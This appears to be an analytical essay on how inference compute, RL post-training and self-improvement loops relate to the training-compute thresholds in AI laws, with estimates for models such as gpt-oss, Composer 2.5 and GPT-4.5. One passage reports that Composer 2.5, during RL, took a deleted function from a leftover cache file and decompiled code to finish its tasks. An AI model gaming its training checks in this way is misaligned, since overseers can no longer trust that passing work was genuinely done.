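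The data are too coarse to confirm such a small difference. Each group of models covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two models from these groups could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 orders apart. The true rate could then be between about 0.8 and 2.3 orders of inference per order of training, before accounting for errors in the compute estimates. The estimated rate is also based on a single score on a single benchmark.

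Ord and Ruiloba Portilla therefore roughly agree on the rate. The GPQA comparison covers about one order of magnitude of training compute, but Ord's example needs nearly three. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus "slightly undermine" Ord's example but that regulators should still allow for a jump in capabilities from inference.

### Tokens are not operations

The GPQA comparison counts tokens, but a smaller model uses fewer operations for each one, since inference takes about 2 × P operations per token. If developers divide training compute optimally between parameters and data, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a 10^25 FLOP model has about 290 billion parameters and a 10^24 FLOP model about 91 billion. The inference compute for the GPQA test is then:

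larger model: 2 × 2.9 × 10^11 × 111,300 ≈ 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP

smaller model: 2 × 9.1 × 10^10 × 1,600,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The smaller model writes 14 times as many tokens but uses only about 4.5 times as many FLOP, or 0.66 orders of magnitude more.

Long chains of reasoning partly offset this advantage, because the model processes each new token together with all the earlier ones. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use this approximation:

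FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (P + 2 × layers × width × context length)

Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. If the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model had 100 layers and a width of 10,000, its 100,000th token would take about three times as many operations as its first. Repeated sampling avoids much of this extra computation because each attempt starts with a short context.

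Smaller models use less compute per token, which also affects which model a developer should train. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best model size at fixed training and inference compute. An inference budget of 140 billion FLOP per token allows one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model or 70 samples from a 1-billion-parameter model. They fitted their equations to 106 small models and found that the best choice was consistently a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

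Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore benefit very differently from extra inference, depending on how their developers used that compute. The experiments covered only models with fewer than a billion parameters and fairly easy tasks, and they counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct. Developers are nevertheless making models smaller relative to the compute-optimal size, by about 42% a year according to Ruiloba Portilla's estimate, although smaller models are also cheaper to run, which is reason enough to make them.

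### Two sizes of gpt-oss

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a closer comparison because the company released them together and both have adjustable reasoning effort. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and the smaller one uses 3.6 billion parameters per token while the larger one uses 5.1 billion. The smaller model therefore uses about 70% as many operations per token, so token counts are a fairly good guide to inference compute here.

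For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla used each model's scores at low and high effort to calculate how many points it gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. He then divided the larger model's gain by the smaller model's. The ratio was 5.15 on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, and below 1 on tau2-bench, which simulates customer-service work. On harder benchmarks, the larger model usually gained more than the smaller one.

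The exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on the smaller model's slope, meaning how many points it gains from ten times the tokens. If ten times the training compute adds 10 points and the smaller model's slope is 7, matching that training gain takes 10/7 ≈ 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. If the slope is only 2, it takes five. On tasks like those in SciCode, the model with more training gains more from longer reasoning, so longer reasoning complements training more than it replaces it. Ruiloba Portilla writes at one point that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks, but his slopes suggest the opposite.

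Each slope comes from only two scores, and a ratio can become very large when the smaller model's slope is close to zero. Hard tasks don't all follow this pattern either. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the same two models on finding errors in individual steps of advanced mathematical solutions. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the smaller model's score from 59.7 to 70.9 and the larger model's from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort by 9.4 points, so longer reasoning more than made up for a ninefold difference in training compute.

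### Experiments on repeated sampling

Ruiloba Portilla leaves out repeated sampling and says that it needs further study. Similarly, Epoch AI says in a note to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the returns to inference might be better than Ord's later estimates suggest, because he mostly considers reasoning effort and not methods such as choosing the best of many answers.

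Repeated sampling can keep producing gains over several orders of magnitude because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that on each attempt, a model has a 10% chance of solving any problem in the easier half of a test and a 0.1% chance of solving any problem in the harder half. The share of problems it solves at least once rises from 5% with one attempt to 33% with 10, 55% with 100 and 82% with 1,000. The first hundred attempts mostly solve the easier half, and later ones solve more of the harder half. Using the average 5% chance of success for every problem would wrongly predict 99% after 100 attempts.

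Brown and colleagues found this steady growth with up to 10,000 attempts on mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, allowing 250 attempts instead of one raised the share an open model could fix from 15.9% to 56%. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt.

When scores were plotted against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, the curves for models in the same family had similar shapes but different starting points. The horizontal distance between two curves shows how many times as many attempts the weaker model needs to match the stronger one. If that distance is similar at every score, the weaker model needs roughly the same multiple throughout. However, extra attempts don't always close the gap. Eight older models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

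Without an automatic way to check answers, the gains from extra attempts leveled off far sooner. On the MATH benchmark, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But when the final answer was chosen by majority vote or by a model that scores answers, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same hundredfold increase in inference compute.

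In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) made a comparison that is easier to convert into training compute. They gave smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models eight attempts at each programming task and the 32-billion-parameter version one attempt. Software ran some of the task's tests on each attempt and selected a program that passed. They then used separate hidden tests to check whether that program was correct.

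| Benchmark | 3B, eight attempts | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 74.2% | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 87.5% | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 58.2% | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The largest model is about 4.3 times the size of the 7B model, so the 7B model took 0.63 orders of magnitude less training compute if the developer trained both on the same amount of text. On MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, the 7B model with eight attempts scores almost the same as the largest model with one. Eight attempts are 0.9 orders of magnitude more than one, so at this rate, replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more attempts. The smaller model's total inference compute is only about 1.9 times as high, because each of its attempts uses fewer operations. The 3B model, with roughly a tenth of the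 largest model's training compute on the same assumption, won on two benchmarks and lost on two.

The larger model could make repeated attempts too, which would restore some of its lead. On BigCodeBench, the 32B model was 8.7 points ahead of the 7B model with one attempt, but only 1.4 points ahead in the share of tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts. Much of its advantage on this benchmark was reliability, which repetition can replace. On LiveCodeBench, it was still 5.7 points ahead with 50 attempts. In a further experiment, 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks had no correct solution even after 500 attempts, so better selection among the attempts couldn't have helped with them.

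Galanti and colleagues also had the smaller model write its own tests. With 50 attempts on BigCodeBench, a compressed version of the 7B model scored 67.9% using the benchmark's tests but only 53.5% using its own, which was lower than the 32B model's score with a single attempt. The generated tests often failed to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that inference compute can replace training compute over a long range when answers are quick to check, but that range therefore depends on having good tests as well as fast ones.

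### Where individual models stop improving

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute measured plateaus by giving the same model more and more tokens, which avoids the main weakness of comparing different models. They tested six models on five benchmarks and added results for an overlapping set of models on two cybersecurity tests. The token limit for each run ranged from 5 million to 100 million, depending on the benchmark. The software summarised earlier work when the context grew too long, and the model could submit new answers after its first.

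| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per run | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

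HealthBench scores clearly plateaued, with a 600-fold increase in tokens adding almost nothing. The small gains on the two software benchmarks partly reflect the large budgets that testers already use for them. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones generally kept improving, though the test had only 12 problems. In 71 cybersecurity exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Software can instantly check whether a model has found the hidden piece of text in each exercise, so these exercises fit the exception for easily checked tasks.

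Most of the useful range of extra inference compute ends well before the curve is flat, because inference can still be improving scores while replacing training compute at a very poor rate. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if it gains at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. If a tenfold increase in training compute added 12 points, as it does among plain models on GPQA Diamond, replacing it at that minimum rate would take 12 orders of magnitude more inference.

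Another test compared one long run with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. A problem counted as solved if any run solved it. Using ten runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models gained less from splitting the tokens, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. As models get better at using a long run, repeated sampling adds less on problems that need sustained work.

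The result for Humanity's Last Exam depends on knowing which of the ten runs is right. Telling the model whether each submission was correct had a similar effect. Further submissions added 25.2 points on that benchmark with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone using a model on an open research question would have no such feedback. The models also didn't always keep a good answer after finding it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the runs without feedback by the first or last submission instead of the best, results fell on most benchmarks.

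None of these results can be converted directly into training compute, because developers don't publish that figure for most of the models. But the results do show that the plateau varies with the task, the model's training, the software around it and the quality of the available checks.

### When the exchange is worth making

Replacing training compute with inference compute makes most sense for someone with only a few tasks. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for training and expects customers to use another 10^25 over the model's lifetime. If it cut training to 10^24 FLOP and kept the same performance by using 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute per task, lifetime inference would rise 25-fold to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would save 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training but use 2.4 × 10^26 more on inference. Epoch AI shows that when an order of magnitude of one kind of compute can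 replace an order of magnitude of the other, using equal amounts of each minimizes total compute. A company with many customers therefore has a strong reason to keep training large models.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls quickly. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Overall, costs fall very roughly five- to tenfold each year, which would cancel a 25-fold increase in inference costs in about 1.4 to 2 years. But much of that reduction comes from replacing old models with new ones, so it doesn't all apply to a model that someone already has.

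## What happens when post-training itself becomes a large training run?

The legal total includes the compute a developer uses for reinforcement learning (RL), but not the compute customers use for longer answers. Counting RL made little difference for the first reasoning models because their RL runs were tiny compared with pretraining. RL compute has since grown much faster than pretraining compute. Once the two are about equal, further increases in RL add substantially to the total, and a model can cross a threshold even if its pretraining alone fell below it.

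### Why the first gains were nearly free

If r is RL compute divided by pretraining compute, and other post-training is small, then:

total training compute = pretraining compute × (1 + r)

The same tenfold increase in RL therefore has very different effects on the total, depending on where it starts.

| RL compute, compared with pretraining | Total, as a multiple of pretraining | Largest pretraining run that keeps the total within 10^25 FLOP |
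|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| 100% | 2 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.1 × 10^23 |

Increasing RL compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute raises total training compute by only 9%. Toby Ord uses these figures in *How well does RL scale* to illustrate the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, which used about ten times as much RL compute as o1. Increasing RL compute from 100% to 1,000% of pre-training compute multiplies the total by 5.5, and beyond that, each tenfold increase in RL compute requires nearly ten times as much total compute.

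DeepSeek's R1-Zero was near the low end for RL compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts its RL at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in which RL used roughly as much compute as pretraining. In October, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level but were probably close. He estimated that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Once RL matches pretraining, another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about 500,000.

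The laws count operations, and a chip performs fewer of them per hour in RL than in pretraining, because RL consists largely of generating text, which runs further below the chip's peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% of peak for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL. If RL runs at half the efficiency of pretraining, a developer that divides its chip time equally between them uses 1.5 times as many operations in total as in pretraining alone, rather than twice as many.

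### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

How soon a model reaches a threshold also depends on how much each increase in RL compute improves it. Ord estimated this from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots scores on the AIME mathematics exam against RL compute, and the other plots them against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the axes are logarithmic and each covers almost exactly a hundredfold range.

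A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL. A chart from the launch of o3 fits this pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. He relied on earlier estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same improvement takes a millionfold increase in RL compute, so each tenfold increase in pretraining is worth a thousandfold increase in RL. He suggests that RL's returns are poor because, per operation, it gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information to learn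 from as next-token prediction does.

These rates suggest that very large RL runs are a bad way to improve a model while staying under a threshold. For a developer that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, increasing RL tenfold would help about as much as increasing pretraining 2.2-fold (10^(1/3)). The extra RL would multiply the total compute counted toward the threshold by 5.5, whereas the extra pretraining would multiply it by only 1.6. But this calculation multiplies several rough estimates, and the RL estimate comes mostly from one company's results on competition mathematics.

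### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI accepted much of Ord's account but doubted the 10,000-fold figure. It objected that he had read slopes off a few data points on axes without numbers, and that such slopes depend on details outsiders can't see. RL methods have also improved. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of training. Developers have since built better and more varied training tasks and applied RL to subjects beyond mathematics and programming, so the returns on one exam don't measure everything they gained from the extra compute.

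As evidence, Epoch AI pointed to the study by Khatri and colleagues, in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero, on comparable tests. If better methods doubled the slope in Ord's calculation, 100 times as much RL would match 100 times as much inference, and 1.5 orders of magnitude more RL would match one order of magnitude more pretraining. Ten times as much RL would then match 4.6 times as much pretraining. If pretraining and RL started with equal compute, scaling pretraining would still take less compute, multiplying the total by 2.8, compared with 5.5 for scaling RL.

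Ord had also argued that RL mainly lets a model make use of longer answers, so its benefits require continued spending on inference. Epoch AI replied that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold each year, which would soon reduce that spending. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI cautioned that the fall may slow, since very small models may never become good general agents, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. Lower inference costs make the gains from RL easier to use, but they don't change how many training operations a developer has to count.

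### What the scaling experiments found

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out how RL results grow with compute, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They described the growth with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the average share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For ScaleRL, the recommended recipe, B was about 2. At that value, three times C_mid yields 90% of the possible gain and ten times yields 99%, so the curve flattens quickly after the midpoint.

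In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. ScaleRL had a ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the other published recipes they tested. They estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 from three repeated runs.

Some changes raised the ceiling without a larger RL run. The software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same words. In an earlier version of the recipe, addressing this mismatch with more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Improvements like this don't show up in a count of operations. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress.

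A stronger starting model raised the performance limit much further. With the same recipe, Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. The study supports Epoch AI's point that better methods make RL more productive, but it also suggests that a given model and recipe reach a limit that more compute won't raise.

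Newer studies make that limit harder to locate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at far more compute than most RL runs can use. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits the results about as well as a curve that levels off. Both predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute used to fit them, but did less well on coding and planning. The argument is about factors of 10,000, so predictions over a twofold range do little to settle it.

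*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the study of small chess models, also found that the points gained from a tenfold increase in RL rose steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. A developer that cuts pretraining to make room for RL under a compute threshold would therefore start from a weaker model and gain less from each tenfold increase in RL.

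The study also estimates RL's growing share of the optimal compute budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Ord's exchange rate leads to a similar answer. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of each kind of compute, and a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth three times as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute, the best share for RL is 25%. Doubling the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute raises that share to 40%. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the chess models were thousands of times smaller than OpenAI's, but neither estimate supports using much more compute for RL than for pretraining.

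### Composer 2.5, an estimate

A company that builds on someone else's published model faces a different choice, because it doesn't have to pay for the pretraining. Cursor, which makes AI programming software, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, states that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL", and divides the compute among Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Composer.

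The 85% includes continued pretraining as well as RL. For the previous version, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text, mostly code, then fine-tuned it briefly and ran RL on coding tasks in a copy of Cursor's own product. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes continued pretraining and RL for the newer version too, but doesn't divide the 85% between them.

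Moonshot's figures allow an estimate of the total. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports 32 billion active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for each token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens of text, then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images to make K2.5.

Base model: 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Composer 2.5 in total: 5.8 × 10^24 / 0.15 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

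Cursor's part: 3.8 × 10^25 − 5.8 × 10^24 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

By this estimate, the base model's training compute is a little over half the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Composer 2.5's is almost four times that threshold, but well below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California and New York laws.

The exact total is uncertain. If Cursor's 15% covers only one of Moonshot's two stages, Cursor's part falls to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the total to about 2.2 × 10^25. Cursor also doesn't say whether it measured compute in operations, chip-hours or money. If it measured chip-hours, and its training ran at half the efficiency of Moonshot's, the total would also be about 2.2 × 10^25. The estimate leaves out Moonshot's own post-training, which would raise the total. But Composer 2.5 passes 10^25 FLOP as long as Cursor used at least three quarters as much compute as Moonshot. Cursor's reported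 share implies 5.7 times as much, so Cursor would have to have overstated its compute almost eightfold for the total to fall below 10^25.

The X post *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026) compares Composer 2.5's budget to pretraining a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens, which would take 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The post gives no derivation, so it supports only a rough estimate of the scale.

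The EU's one-third test for modified models can be applied without these token counts. If the 85% is a share of operations and the other 15% covers all of Moonshot's training, Cursor's training took 85/15 ≈ 5.7 times the original compute, or 17 times the one-third mark. Composer 2.5 therefore appears to be one of the few modifications that exceed that mark. A threshold on cumulative compute works as intended here, because a company that adds a large training run to a base model below the threshold can't cross it unnoticed.

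The extra compute bought a specialised improvement. Composer 2 used the same base model, so the differences between the versions come from Cursor's training.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| CursorBench v3.1, default effort | 52.2% | 63.2% | 61.6% |

These are all coding tests, and Cursor designed the last one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still far ahead on Terminal-Bench, at 82.7%. A general-purpose model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would presumably be better than Composer 2.5 at most tasks other than coding, so total compute may overstate the general capability of a model like Composer 2.5. In the earlier studies of RL on small models, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts often stayed flat or fell. With Composer 2, however, Cursor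 found that the average score and the best score over several attempts both kept rising during RL.

Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. By the estimate above, that would be nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would exceed the state thresholds as well.

### Work that stays outside the final run

Other developers may also move back toward larger training-compute totals. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the company had worked out how to scale post-training productively. It also thought that developing GPT-5, including experiments, had probably taken more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

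Such experiments take up most of the research budget. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs would make up a larger share of operations than of spending. The EU's total would include some of this work, mainly the private synthetic data, but not the experiments. A company that learns from others which RL recipes work can therefore skip many of the experiments without changing its legal total.

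### Turning inference into training

The plateaus in inference scaling limit what a model with fixed parameters can do. A developer might get around them by giving a model a lot of inference compute and training its successor on the results. The successor would produce in one attempt what its predecessor needed many attempts to find. With the same inference compute, it could solve harder problems and produce better training data for the next round.

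Ruiloba Portilla traces this argument to Ord and compares the process to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained without records of human games:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A search uses those estimates to explore many continuations, and arrives at a better choice of move than the network would make alone. Researchers call this amplification.
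3. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice, and the eventual winner, directly from the position. This is the distillation step.
4. The improved network guides the next search.

For language models, the amplification step could be long reasoning, repeated sampling or a scaffold. One round needn't take much compute. If the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model made 100 attempts at each of a million problems, at 5,000 tokens per attempt, it would use 10^23 FLOP. Training on one good solution to each problem would add 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The whole round would use just over 1% of the model's pretraining compute, and the EU would count all of the round's compute if the generated data stayed private. After ten rounds, the total including pretraining would be barely past 10^25 FLOP. That total is a poor guide to how far such a loop could go, which depends on how much each round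 improves the model.

RL on checkable problems is already a simple loop of this kind, since the model makes many attempts and learns from the better ones. Its diminishing returns are a reason to doubt that repetition alone leads to unlimited improvement. Most work also lacks Go's advantage of having rules that always determine who won. In other domains, a loop can reinforce mistakes that its checks miss. During RL on tasks that involved rebuilding deleted features, Composer 2.5 once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file instead of working it out, and another time decompiled existing code to reconstruct a missing interface.

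Cursor's models show several partial versions of the loop. Jain, Warner and Zhai, in *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, describe how Composer 1.5 prepared practice environments for Composer 2, rather than answers to copy. One agent examined a software project and proposed ten commands that should work if the project were correctly installed. A second agent received three of those commands and tried to get the project running. If it had not succeeded after five rounds, the system discarded the project. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, which includes this sort of installation work, compared with 47.9% for Composer 1.5. Jain and colleagues therefore expected Composer 2 to be better at preparing environments for the next generation.

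For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and made them harder as the model improved. It also used a technique closer to AlphaGo Zero's. When the model made a specific mistake, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, the training software inserted a hint there, such as a list of the available tools. The extra information improved the model's probabilities for the next step, as extra search did in AlphaGo Zero, and training moved the probabilities the model gave without the hint toward the improved ones.

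Developers can also train a model on customers' use of it. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes collecting users' responses to the deployed model as rewards and releasing an updated version as often as every five hours. The same generated text then serves a customer and trains the model, which makes it harder to separate uncounted inference from counted training.

None of these examples shows how much a full loop adds. Ruiloba Portilla looked for indirect signs in public data on many models. One is the trend toward smaller models trained on more text, which makes it cheaper to generate large amounts of reasoning. He also estimated the cost of running a standard set of tests with the cheapest model that reaches a given score. The median fall in that cost was 73-fold a year, much faster than Epoch AI's estimate of five- to tenfold. But his estimate is unstable. Weighting the trends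 by their precision gives a 32,000-fold annual fall, or 27-fold if he excludes one outlying score level.

Smaller models and cheaper inference would make a loop more affordable, but serving customers is reason enough for developers to want both. The data don't show whether developers spend the savings on training material, or whether that material makes the next model better than other data would. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that he can't observe the loop, though he considers it a more serious challenge to thresholds than extra inference by users.

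Shrinking models may also work against it. He cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks however much data they see, because common tasks take up their limited capacity. If that also holds for data written by a predecessor, a loop that keeps the model small would eventually need a larger one, and training that model on the same number of tokens would add more to the legal total.

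## Have models below a threshold matched models far above it?

They have on some tests. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, trained with about a third of the compute set by the EU's upper threshold, scores the same on difficult science questions as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which probably took some 60 times as much compute as R1. But GPT-4.5 answers twice as many factual questions correctly from memory. Models below the threshold have caught up with much larger ones mainly on tasks where reasoning helps, and part of the progress comes from better pretraining.

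The table lists six models in order of release, with the scores their developers published, except for GPT-4's score, which comes from the GPQA paper. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software bugs, and SimpleQA tests them on short factual questions that they answer without looking anything up. The developers used different scaffolds for SWE-bench Verified, so differences of a few points on it mean little.

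| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | 36% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59% | 42% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 72% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-4.5 | Perhaps 2 × 10^26 | 71% | 38% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 5 × 10^24 | 80% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | Less than GPT-4.5 | 86% | 75% | 55% |

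### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. In the past it increased compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation, according to Epoch AI, so half a generation would mean a tenfold increase over GPT-4. That extrapolation would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York, though the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. Epoch AI concludes only that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 could be on either side of the thresholds.

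GPT-5 nevertheless did much better than GPT-4.5 at coding, search and science. Epoch AI explains why with a round-number example. With older methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With reasoning methods, the developer could get the same performance from $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because post-training a large one takes more time and more compute for experiments, and because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding.

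Measurements of pretraining loss help separate the base model's contribution from what OpenAI added later. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.876 to about 42%. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, because that comes after pretraining.

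Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The extra pretraining behind GPT-4.5 produced a better base model and a score 10 index points higher than GPT-4o's. Post-training and longer answers raised o3's score by 22 points with almost no change in the base model. These figures don't show how much of the 22 points came from post-training and how much from longer answers.

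Converting the 22 points to compute gives a wide range. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, took less than three times GPT-4's compute to train. If GPT-4o took one to three times GPT-4's compute and GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's, the 10-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 took 3.3 to 10 times as much compute. At that rate, a 22-point rise corresponds to 14 to 160 times as much compute.

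GPT-5 probably follows the same pattern as o3. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart of pretraining loss, and GPT-5 was released between them. Its lead over GPT-4.5 therefore seems to come almost entirely from work after pretraining.

Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have about the same pretraining loss, but they score 130, 133 and 140 on the index. When Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning, it assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was made by giving the older model more post-training, and the similar losses support that assumption.

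Some gains after pretraining had little to do with long reasoning. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's October 2024 model. The Anthropic model was smaller and had no extended thinking mode.

### gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4

Unlike GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4 fall on opposite sides of the EU's upper threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, four times as much. Yet gpt-oss-120b scores 80% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 36% for GPT-4.

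The GPT-4 estimate agrees with leaked information about the hardware. According to an analysis cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, training took 2.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

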